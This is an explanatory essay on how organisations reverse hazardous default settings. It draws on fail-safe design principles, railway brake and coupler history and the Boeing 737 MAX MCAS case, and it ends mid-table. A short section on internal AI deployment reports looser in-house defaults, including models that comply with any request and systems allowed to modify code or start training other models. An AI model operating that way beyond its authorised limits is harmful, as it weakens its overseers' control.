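# How AI developers and other organisations reverse hazardous default settings

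## What a default is and how its reversal can be dated

A default is the setting, behaviour or level of access that applies unless someone chooses another. A default is hazardous if it can lead to serious harm in ordinary use or in a foreseeable failure. An organisation reverses a hazardous default when it replaces it with one intended to be safer. The reversal is partial if the hazard remains for some users or under some conditions.

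Companies that develop AI systems set defaults when they decide how a chatbot responds to a user who has expressed no preference, which networks a model can reach while engineers test it, and what an AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as running commands, as well as answer) may do without asking. Other industries have been finding and replacing dangerous defaults for well over a century. Their history is relevant to AI because it can help show whether organisations give up a hazardous default when they learn of the hazard or only when somebody gets hurt. Answering that question requires a clear definition of a default and a way to date its end.

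### Settings, failure states and access

The most familiar defaults are settings that the user can change. A new phone shows the text of incoming messages on its locked screen until the owner turns the previews off. The manufacturer chooses the initial setting, and an owner who knows about the option can change it in a few seconds.

Machines also have a state that they enter when something fails. On a gas hob with a flame-failure device, the flame heats a sensor that keeps the gas valve open. If a draught blows the flame out, the sensor cools and the valve shuts. Without the device, the gas keeps flowing. The person cooking chooses neither outcome and may not be in the kitchen. Changing a failure state usually means changing the hardware, so the manufacturer makes that decision.

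Inside organisations, defaults often determine who has access to what. A new project gets a folder on the company's shared drive, and every employee can open that folder until someone restricts it. Permissive access is attractive because everything works on the first day. *Control access*, an online lesson about the private-network product Tailscale, describes this trade-off between convenience and security. Tailscale blocks any connection that no rule allows, but each new network comes with a starter policy that lets every device reach every other device on every port. The network therefore stays open unless an administrator changes that policy.

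### The fail-safe principle

A fail-safe default leaves a system in its safer state when something breaks or when nobody has given permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic statement of the idea for computers, as one of eight design principles for protecting stored information. The principle reads "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", and the paper credits it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The system refuses access to everyone at the start, and the designer then lists the conditions under which it allows access. *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security, was still showing students the page with this principle in 2017 (Levchenko, 2017).

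The principle guards against designers' mistakes. In a large system some files or functions will get too little thought, and an overlooked file stays closed if the default is refusal but open if the default is access. The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A person who is wrongly refused will complain, probably the same day, but a person who is wrongly admitted has no reason to, and in normal use nobody tries to open files that should be closed to them. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a mechanism built on permission tends to fail safely and visibly, while one built on exclusion can fail dangerously and go unnoticed for a long time. This difference in visibility helps explain how a hazardous default can survive for years without anybody defending it.

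Refusing by default is not always safe, however. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Locking the door keeps burglars out but could kill people trying to escape a fire. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that refusal is safe if a system's purpose is to use information, because the person refused still has whatever information they had before. Refusal can be unsafe when software controls a physical object. If heating software refuses a resident manual control during a freezing week, the software ends in a permitted state but the resident has a cold house. Massacci concludes that designers have to ask, for each machine, whether withholding control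 is safe. An AI agent that can both read files and operate equipment raises both problems.

### How strongly defaults hold

Defaults matter because people are slow to change settings that do not suit them. The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. Countries that register people as donors unless they object report rates in the high nineties per cent, while countries that ask people to sign up report rates in the tens, but these countries also differ in other ways. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) covers studies that compared directly a group that had to opt in to an option with a group that had the same option preselected and had to opt out. It includes 58 datasets from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants in all.

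Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, the average difference in uptake was about 27 percentage points. This effect is large by the standards of behavioural research, even though the change can be as small as one word on a form.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two, preselecting the option reduced its uptake. Sampling error accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation, so the effects did differ in size between studies. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and, less certainly, worse in environmental ones. They also worked better where people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as the existing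 state of affairs. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no link between a default's effect and how easy it was to switch, but few of the studies deliberately varied ease of switching, and the ratings came from two coders working from descriptions of each design. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, add that defaults favouring action had more influence when people had little time to decide.

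Journals prefer striking results, which could inflate the average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, were much more pessimistic about a different and larger collection of studies, which covered many sorts of "nudge" (a change in how someone presents a choice, intended to alter behaviour without forbidding anything). For interventions in the structure of a choice, the class that includes defaults, their correction cut the estimated effect from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was then almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. A second analysis, which kept only the most precise result from each study, gave 0.23 and modestly favoured a real effect. Neither analysis separates defaults from the rest of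 the class. A reasonable reading is that defaults often hold, that 27 points may well be too high as a typical figure, and that the average is not a sound basis for forecasting the effect of a particular default.

These experiments also concern people who knew they had a choice. Nobody makes a choice when a system enters its failure state, and the people put at risk by inherited access may never learn that a choice existed. In both situations the default alone determines the outcome, which is clear without a meta-analysis.

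### Four dates and a trigger

Four dates describe the history of a hazardous default:

- when someone first documented the hazard;
- when the default first did serious harm;
- when the organisation decided on the change;
- when the change took effect in use.

The first date is that of the earliest written record, so people may have known of the hazard earlier. The second date may be missing, which is the best case. The fourth often comes long after the third, particularly where old equipment stays in service.

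The trigger is the event or pressure that best explains why the reversal came when it did. It may be an accident, a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), or a demonstration (a deliberate public proof, usually by outside researchers, that a hazard is real). Otherwise it is a measurement that shows how common or how large the problem is, a protest by users or the public, a lawsuit, or an order from a court or regulator. The trigger explains only the timing, because the hazard was a reason to act from the day somebody documented it.

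An invented example shows how the dates work. A company sells portable electric heaters that resume heating at their last setting after a power cut.

| Date | Event | Role |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | A test engineer writes a memo warning that a heater could restart in an empty house with washing draped over it | Hazard first documented |
| May 2011 | An owner comes home to a scorched towel and writes to the company | Near miss |
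| October 2013 | A consumer magazine films a restarting heater as it sets a towel alight | Demonstration |
| January 2014 | Managers approve a new control board that stays off until someone presses the switch | Change decided |
| June 2014 | A restarting heater causes a house fire and injures two people | First serious harm |
| February 2015 | Heaters with the new board reach the shops | Change takes effect, for new buyers only |

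The company had the hazard on file for more than six years before the first accident. Its managers decided on the change five months before the fire, so the fire could not have forced it. A newspaper reader in February 2015 would naturally conclude that it had, because the safer heater came eight months after the fire. The reversal is only partial, since every heater already sold still restarts by itself.

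The magazine's film came out three months before the decision and is the obvious candidate for its trigger. But if the minutes of the January meeting record that the supplier of the old control board was about to stop making it, the company needed a new board anyway, and the film may have influenced the new board's design, or only the press release. If the decision had instead been made in September 2014, after the fire, the order of events would fit the newspaper's story, but the fire may still have had little effect. If a revised product standard, published in 2013, already required every manufacturer to make the change by the spring of 2015, the fire could have brought the decision forward by a few months at most.

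There is a statistical reason for caution as well. Suppose that accidents of some type happen at random, once a year on average across an industry, and that they have no influence whatever on anyone's decisions. The chance that at least one accident falls in the twelve months before any given decision is still 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. If five years pass between the first documentation of the hazard and the decision, the chance that no accident comes first is e⁻⁵, which is below 1 per cent. Slow organisations will thus appear to learn from accidents whatever really moves them. (Accident records have a selection bias of their own, which belongs with the statistical studies.)

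Better evidence of cause comes from documents that predate the accident, such as budgets, contracts and draft rules. It also comes from checking whether competitors that had no accident made the same change in the same year, and whether the same company had done nothing after earlier accidents of the same type. An accident looks like a convincing trigger when plans changed soon after it and nothing else favoured the same change.

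### What counts as deployment of an AI system

The date on which an AI system's default takes effect depends on what counts as "in use". People usually say a company has deployed a model once customers can use it, but developers use their own models much earlier. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use much the same definition and distinguish it from development, when engineers have built a tool but no one is using it for work yet. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that some systems may never be released outside the company.

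Defaults inside the company also tend to be looser. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions of models that comply with any request, and systems allowed to modify experimental code or start training other models. Companies accept this because the users are employees and the restrictions reduce performance.

Laws differ in how they treat a model used only inside the company that developed it. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but they also require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Some of these duties begin when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, a word that neither statute defines. Kwon and Casper think the European Union's AI Act's reference to putting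 a system into service for one's "own use" suggests that the Act covers internal use, while Pistillo regards the question as open. Companies' own rules can also apply before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, regardless of any plans to deploy it.

To date a default, it is sensible to count a system as deployed once anyone, employee or customer, relies on it for real work. This rule will not always give a single date, because a model can gradually go from experiment to routine tool without a clear launch. Test environments fall outside the rule, but their defaults can still be hazardous if the system being tested can reach anything beyond the test. Internal use and testing also leave fewer traces. Kwon and Casper point out that internal products don't generate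 the user reports, outside research and press coverage that public ones do, so the first record of an internal hazard may stay in a company's files until the company chooses to publish it.

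## Railway brakes in Britain and the United States, 1875–1900

In the late 1870s, a British railway company could choose between two kinds of continuous brake, which the driver could apply along the whole train from the engine. Older trains relied on separate hand brakes worked by different men. The two continuous brakes did much the same job in ordinary running, but if a train separated, one kind released itself and the other applied itself.

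### What happens when a train divides

The simple, or non-automatic, vacuum brake uses a pipe that runs the length of the train, with flexible hoses between the carriages. To stop, the driver uses a jet of steam to draw air out of the pipe, and atmospheric pressure then forces the brake blocks against the wheels. Letting air back in releases them. If a coupling breaks on a hill, the hoses pull apart, air enters both open ends and the brakes stop working on both halves of the train. The rear half has no engine to restore the vacuum, so only a guard's hand brake can keep it from rolling away.

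An automatic brake, by contrast, comes on when the pipe loses its vacuum or pressure. In the vacuum version, the engine keeps air out of the pipe while the train is running, and the vacuum holds the brakes off. In the version by the American inventor George Westinghouse, the pipe contains compressed air and each carriage has its own reservoir. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on the carriage lets air from the reservoir push the brakes on. If the hoses part, the brakes come on automatically in both halves of the train. This fail-safe default follows the same logic as Saltzer and Schroeder's later rule for computers. The train can move only while the vacuum or pressure is maintained, just as a computer should grant access only while a required condition is met. The drawback is that a leaking hose can stop an otherwise sound train.

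### The Newark trials and the companies' delay

In 1875 a Royal Commission on railway accidents had competing brakes tested near Newark, in the English Midlands. Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter from an American book of about 1879, describes the trials. Eight brakes competed, each on a train of an engine and thirteen carriages, and Westinghouse's automatic brake won clearly. The engineers recorded about seventy runs over six working days. Trains with only hand brakes took 1,120 yards to stop from an average of 47 miles an hour. The commission concluded that a properly equipped train should stop within 275 yards from 50 miles an hour on the level, with the distance varying roughly as the square of the speed. At 47 miles an hour that gives about 243 yards, less than a quarter of the hand-brake distance.

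On 30 August 1877 the Board of Trade, the government department that inspected railways, sent the companies a circular with five requirements. A brake should act instantly when a driver or guard applied it, apply itself in an accident, work on every vehicle, be in regular daily use, and be made of durable materials. Smith's vacuum brake, the most popular simple brake, failed three of the five, but companies kept installing it. In the second half of 1878 they fitted continuous brakes to about 1,200 carriages, 530 of which got Smith's.

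The inspectors could recommend changes but could not compel companies to make them. In 1878 one inspector, Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, investigated a serious collision on the Great Northern Railway of Ireland between two parts of a train that had separated. He told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it, and the company's secretary replied that the simple vacuum brake was only on trial. Eleven years later a minister confirmed that the company was still using the simple vacuum brake, as recorded in *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company* in Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament.

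The clearest account of the companies' reasons for delay is in Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading*, an 1886 debate on a bill by the MP Francis Channing that would have let the Board of Trade enforce its standards. One reason was cost. The simple vacuum brake was cheap to buy and easy to understand, and accidents added little to the companies' expenses. By Channing's figures, compensation for injuries cost at most a halfpenny per train-mile, against running costs of thirty pence or more. J. C. Bolton, speaking for the Caledonian Railway, replied that a single recent accident had cost his company £55,000, about 1 per cent of dividend.

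Sir Joseph Pease, who spoke for railway directors generally, said that nobody had yet settled which brake was best. He had a point, but the companies were partly responsible for the difficulty. The locomotive superintendent of the London and North Western, one of the country's largest railways, had helped invent a brake that did not meet the Board's requirements, and by June 1879 the company had fitted it to 2,052 carriages despite an explicit warning. Trains that mixed carriages with incompatible brakes had to rely on hand brakes, so each year without agreement added to the number of carriages that would need converting.

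Other speakers defended the managers' freedom to decide. Henry Robertson, a railway engineer and MP, thought regulation would take away a responsibility that managers carried, and Edward Stanhope feared it would halt invention. Even A. J. Mundella, the minister in charge, was wary of moving responsibility from the companies to his own department. The House sent the bill to a committee, but it never became law. In May 1888, according to Hansard, the Board still had no power to make a company adopt any particular brake.

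### The Armagh accident

On the morning of 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion left Armagh for the coast at Warrenpoint. All fifteen vehicles had the simple vacuum brake. The railway was the Great Northern of Ireland, which Hutchinson had advised in 1878, and he investigated again after the accident. His Board of Trade report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, reconstructs what happened in detail.

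The engine stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long climb at 1 in 75. A Mr Elliott, chief clerk to the traffic manager, was in charge and decided to take the front five vehicles on to the next station, then come back for the other ten. The crew put stones behind some of the wheels, and the rear guard said that he had screwed down his hand brake. The assistant guard then uncoupled the train and disconnected the brake pipes, which left the ten rear vehicles with no brake except the one in the guard's compartment. When the driver tried to start, the front portion rolled back a foot or so and bumped the rear. The wheels crushed the stones, and the ten vehicles began rolling down the hill.

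An ordinary passenger train was already climbing towards the runaway carriages. The line did not use the block system, which admits only one train at a time to each section of track. The carriages ran about a mile and a half and were probably doing 40 miles an hour when they struck the train's engine. By 8 July, the date of the report, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 had been injured. Later counts put the dead at 80.

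Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible. When Hutchinson repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train, the hand brake held all ten vehicles against the bump. So on the day of the collision, either the guard had not applied it fully or one of the passengers packed in beside it had turned the handle. Hutchinson also criticised the choice of a weak engine and an inexperienced driver, and the locking of the carriage doors. An automatic brake would have held the rear carriages once the pipes were parted, whatever anyone had done with the handle. He concluded that such a brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, and that the block system would have made it less severe.

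No court convicted anyone. The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* recounts that one jury could not agree on a verdict for Elliott and a second acquitted him. Channing had complained in 1886 that the law pursued signalmen and drivers after fatal accidents, but never the directors who had refused the equipment.

### How much of the change Armagh caused

The Armagh collision probably triggered the law. Six days after it, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, promised only that he would consider legislation if Hutchinson's report supported it (Hansard, 18 June 1889). Hutchinson's finding follows from the way the brake works, and he had told the same company the same thing in 1878. Those are reasons to trust it, although he knew of the minister's condition when he wrote and had wanted automatic brakes for years. The minister introduced a bill a week after the report and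 a reduced one on 30 July. The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August 1889, 79 days after the collision and twelve years to the day after the circular.

The law's content was much older. The Royal Commission had recommended wider powers for the Board in 1877, and a government bill of 1884 had contained them. A disaster of the same type as Armagh had killed 24 people at Penistone in 1884. Channing blamed it on the failure of a similar vacuum brake, but Parliament passed no such law then. Parliament may have acted after Armagh because that accident killed three times as many people, many of them children, and because the inspector's earlier warning to the company was on record.

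The Act let the Board order any company to do three things by a set date: adopt the block system, interlock its points and signals so that they could not conflict, and use continuous brakes on all passenger trains. The brakes had to meet five conditions, essentially those of 1877. Lord Balfour told the House of Lords that the government would not name a brand because several brakes already in service qualified (Hansard, 22 August 1889). Companies could also borrow specifically to pay for the work. These provisions answered most of the companies' objections about rival systems and cost.

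Many British carriages already had automatic brakes by then. In August 1881, according to Hansard, only 11 per cent of passenger carriages in the United Kingdom had brakes that met the Board's requirements, and only seven of ninety companies had adopted them. By June 1889 the picture was as follows, in figures that Channing put to Hicks Beach and the minister accepted as practically correct:

| Railways | Position in June 1889 |
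|---|---|
| England | 18 per cent of stock without a continuous brake; 22 per cent with one that did not comply; so about 60 per cent compliant |
| Scotland | 40 per cent of vehicles without a continuous brake; the Highland Railway's brake not self-acting |
| Ireland (four principal lines) | Automatic brakes on one engine and six vehicles |

These vehicle counts do not show how many trains had full protection, because one carriage without a compatible brake could interrupt the brake connection along a train.

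English companies had made most of the change before the law required it. If compliance rose from 11 to 60 per cent in eight years, it grew by about six points a year, and at that pace England would have finished around 1896. This estimate is rough, because the first figure covers the whole kingdom and adoption tends to slow among the last companies. It suggests that the Act sped up the change in England by a few years. In Ireland nothing comparable was under way, and the company that ran the Armagh train had ignored specific advice for eleven years. The accident probably caused the change there by leading to the Act.

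Even then, the railways took time to comply. In August 1890 Hicks Beach told the Commons that he had delayed the orders for many principal companies because of a difficulty with trains that combined passenger carriages and goods wagons (Hansard). The Great Northern of Ireland had promised to comply but had not yet received its order. In September 1893 the Highland Railway was still running some trains without automatic brakes, and the Board had just extended the company's deadline from August to the end of December (Hansard).

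### Couplings, brakemen and the American law

Hicks Beach's first bill had also dealt with couplings, to protect the men who went between goods wagons to join and separate them. He dropped those clauses after what he called "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard, 23 July 1889). One MP, M'Laren, blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies (Hansard, 2 August 1889). Railway work killed far more people than train crashes did. Mundella had told the Commons in 1886 that 6,584 railway employees had died in service over eleven years. They died one or two at a time, but at about 600 a year their deaths equalled the Armagh toll every seven weeks.

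In the United States, the same kind of steady harm did eventually lead to a law. Freight trains used link-and-pin couplers. As two cars came together, a worker stood between them to guide an iron link into a socket and drop a pin through it. To slow the train, brakemen ran along the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car. Both defaults were dangerous even when everything worked as intended. Eli Janney had applied to patent a safer coupler, which locked on contact, in April 1873, but it was of little use to a railway if neighbouring railways' cars did not have it.

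Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and farm-news editor, took up the brakemen's cause in the 1870s after he saw one lose fingers while coupling cars. He wrote to newspapers, argued with railway managers at their conventions and, as a state railroad commissioner in the 1880s, pressed for trials of automatic brakes on freight trains. The trials, held at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887, showed that on a fifty-car train the brakes came on so much later at the back than at the front that the rear cars ran violently into those ahead. Westinghouse had largely solved this with a faster valve by the end of 1887. After that, expense and the need for every railway to change together explain the delay in adopting automatic brakes better than technical problems do.

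Coffin then lobbied Congress, where official casualty counts strengthened his case. President Benjamin Harrison cited them in his message of December 1892, reporting that 2,660 railway employees had died and 26,140 had been injured in the year to June 1891. Coupling accounted for nearly 16 per cent of the deaths and over 36 per cent of the injuries, or roughly 420 deaths and 9,400 injuries.

President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. It required couplers that joined automatically and that workers could release without going between the cars, and enough power brakes on each train for the driver to control its speed from the engine. Railways had until January 1898 to comply, but at their request the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended the deadline to August 1900. A few days after the deadline, a brakeman named Johnson lost a hand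 in Utah while trying to join an engine to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types did not work together. A federal appeals court ruled that this satisfied the Act, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1904.

The commission recorded about 430 deaths and 11,000 injuries from coupling in the year to June 1893, and about 200 deaths and fewer than 3,000 injuries in the year to June 1901, even though railways employed more people by then. Much of the fall came before the final deadline, as railways re-equipped their cars. Measurement and protest together prompted the American law, and no single accident explains its timing. The process took about twenty years, compared with the twelve years between the circular and the Act in Britain.

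| | Britain: brakes that release when a train divides | United States: link-and-pin couplers and hand brakes on freight trains |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | August 1877 at the latest | April 1873 at the latest |
| First serious harm | 1884 at the latest (Penistone) | No identifiable date; routine by the 1870s |
| Change decided | 30 August 1889 | 2 March 1893 |
| Change took effect | Company by company from 1890; the Highland Railway's deadline was December 1893 | Gradually from 1893; final deadline August 1900 |

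## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software, 2012–2020

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered passenger service in May 2017, had software that could push the aircraft towards the ground when one sensor near its nose failed. The simple vacuum brake was dangerous for the opposite reason, since it did nothing when its pipe broke. The software did this on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 passengers and crew. By the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already decided that the software must change, but airlines were still waiting for the new version.

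The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and harshly criticised Boeing and the FAA. Boeing disputes some of the criticism, but the dates and internal messages in the report come mostly from Boeing's and the FAA's own files.

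### Why Boeing added the software

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It decided it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits so low that the previous version's engines were only 17 inches above the ground. The larger engines did not fit in the same place, so engineers mounted them higher and further forward.

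The move changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the nose was already high and the pilot added power, the thrust pitched it higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules required the force to change smoothly. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found them unsatisfactory and decided to use software instead.

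The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilot, for up to ten seconds at a time. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with electric switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. To end the cycle, the crew had to cut power to the stabiliser with two other switches.

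### One sensor and a silent alert

Every 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read falsely high, the software responded as if the aircraft were approaching a stall, and kept responding for as long as the false reading lasted. Comparing the two sensors could have shown that one was wrong, though not which one, and MCAS could then have stayed off. That would have been the fail-safe default, because an aircraft in ordinary flight does not need MCAS.

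Boeing denied that this was a single point of failure. In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS and a trained pilot together made up the system, so the pilot was the backup. The design assumed that a pilot would react in about four seconds, but an internal email of 1 November 2012 described a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA or the airlines. Most of the pilots meant to act as the backup did not know that MCAS existed.

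The aircraft was supposed to alert the crew if its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional angle-of-attack display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, when it launched a later model. It kept delivering aircraft with the fault and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash. This is an example of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have pointed crews and mechanics towards the faulty sensor.

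### How the software's authority grew

In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more authority over the stabiliser. Boeing acknowledged in a December 2018 presentation to the FAA that its engineers had analysed single and multiple failures before the redesign and had not repeated the analysis afterwards. The hazard table still used the earlier limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Engineers had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation.

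In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an employee in the same role asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. That same month, after a test pilot had trouble countering repeated activations, an engineer wrote that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up in a "large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position, but he did not think this was a safety problem. Boeing did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

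Boeing also had a commercial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify on the MAX with no more than 16 hours of training and no time in a simulator. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that emphasising that the software was new could bring "greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

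Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about the system, but an international panel of aviation authorities found that this information had reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for the FAA to recognise what the system could do. This would have weakened the FAA's review even if nobody at Boeing had meant to deceive it.

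### From the first crash to the second

The first known warning in service was a near miss. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but left out the stabiliser movement and the switches that had stopped it.

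The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

On 6 November Boeing sent pilots a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order to the aircraft's operators. Boeing and the FAA both told crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the name was not in the pilots' manuals and might have confused them in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. It required no training on MCAS, and the signs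 of a failed sensor differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which slowed diagnosis. Most crews learned of MCAS from a message that Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November, after many airlines had asked for more information.

Boeing was already planning to change the software. On 27 November one of its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA expected the fix by July 2019. In late January Boeing proposed that pilots need only read written material about MCAS. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original software, which brought the fleet to 387.

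### The estimate of 15 further crashes

On 3 December 2018 the FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology to forecast the danger. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that regulators make such forecasts because only an aircraft out of service is absolutely safe, and they have to manage the risk in the others.

The FAA assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated falsely, and that the MAX fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. Even allowing for the directive to pilots, it forecast 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not changed. The House committee gives that life as 30 years and Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted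 Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45, so the forecast amounts to a fatal crash every two or three years.

An FAA review board in Seattle considered the forecast on 11 December 2018. The House committee made it public exactly a year later, FlightGlobal reported. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten fatal accidents or fewer, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX at once. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, an FAA representative replied that the agency had known from the start that the aircraft was unsafe in this respect, and that the analysis had helped it choose a response. The representative added that such analyses often overstate the danger.

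Managers might have found the forecast tolerable because it implied only about a 3 per cent chance of a crash in the eight months before the expected fix in July 2019. This rough estimate assumes that each of 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, so that 15.4 accidents is one for about every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. It also assumes that an average of 400 aircraft were flying during the eight months, which adds up to about 270 years of service. If each aircraft flies for 45 years, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. This explanation is reconstructed, because the FAA refused to give the committee its internal messages about the forecast, and Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, said that he was not familiar with the details.

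The result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of all crews failed to cope, the same calculation would predict about one crash before July. By December 2018 the FAA knew of two flights with a failed sensor, both by the same aircraft. One crashed, and on the other a third pilot told the crew what to do. These flights gave little support for a success rate of 99 per cent, although two is a tiny sample, both took place before the directive, and crews may have handled other failures without anyone noticing. Boeing had also not told the FAA about its own test pilot's slow reaction.

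The National Academies' expert panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the method. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 forecast with the panel.

### The grounding and the new design

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with no known technical faults, but its left angle-of-attack sensor soon began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

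Other countries' regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. By 12 March, those in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had done so, and airlines in several other countries had stopped flying it. That evening, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review gave it no basis for grounding the aircraft.

The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid flight paths of the two crashed aircraft. It also reported that investigators had found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS operates only when the flaps are retracted. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX at three o'clock that afternoon, citing this evidence and newly refined satellite data.

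In effect, the other regulators grounded the aircraft until someone could show that it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes were alike before it would do the same. The other regulators' approach matches Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that computers should deny access by default. The FAA's position is harder to defend because the agency had already forecast further crashes, and neither it nor Boeing had made that forecast public.

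In October 2019 Boeing set out its planned changes to the software:

| Feature | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Acted on one sensor | Turns on only if both sensors agree |
| Repetition | Could activate again and again on a false reading | Activates only once in response to a false reading |
| Strength | Could push the nose down until the crew lost control | Has a maximum limit, which the pilot can always override with the control column |

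The first change makes the safer state the default, since MCAS now stays off when the sensors conflict. The other two limit the damage if both sensors are wrong in the same way. Boeing also promised fuller manuals and new training, after years of arguing that pilots did not need to know about MCAS.

The fix was expected to take six weeks but took two years. In January 2020 the flight computers of a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software. In April Boeing announced two more software problems, one of which could send the stabiliser out of control without MCAS being involved. Bundles of wires were also too close together, which created a remote risk of losing control of the stabiliser. In August the FAA proposed an order that required separating the wires and installing new software to prevent false activation of MCAS. It approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020.

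The four dates are as follows:

| | Date |
|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | 1 November 2012 for slow reactions to a false activation; December 2015 for reliance on one sensor |
| First serious harm | 29 October 2018 |
| Change decided | 7 November 2018, by the FAA's later account |
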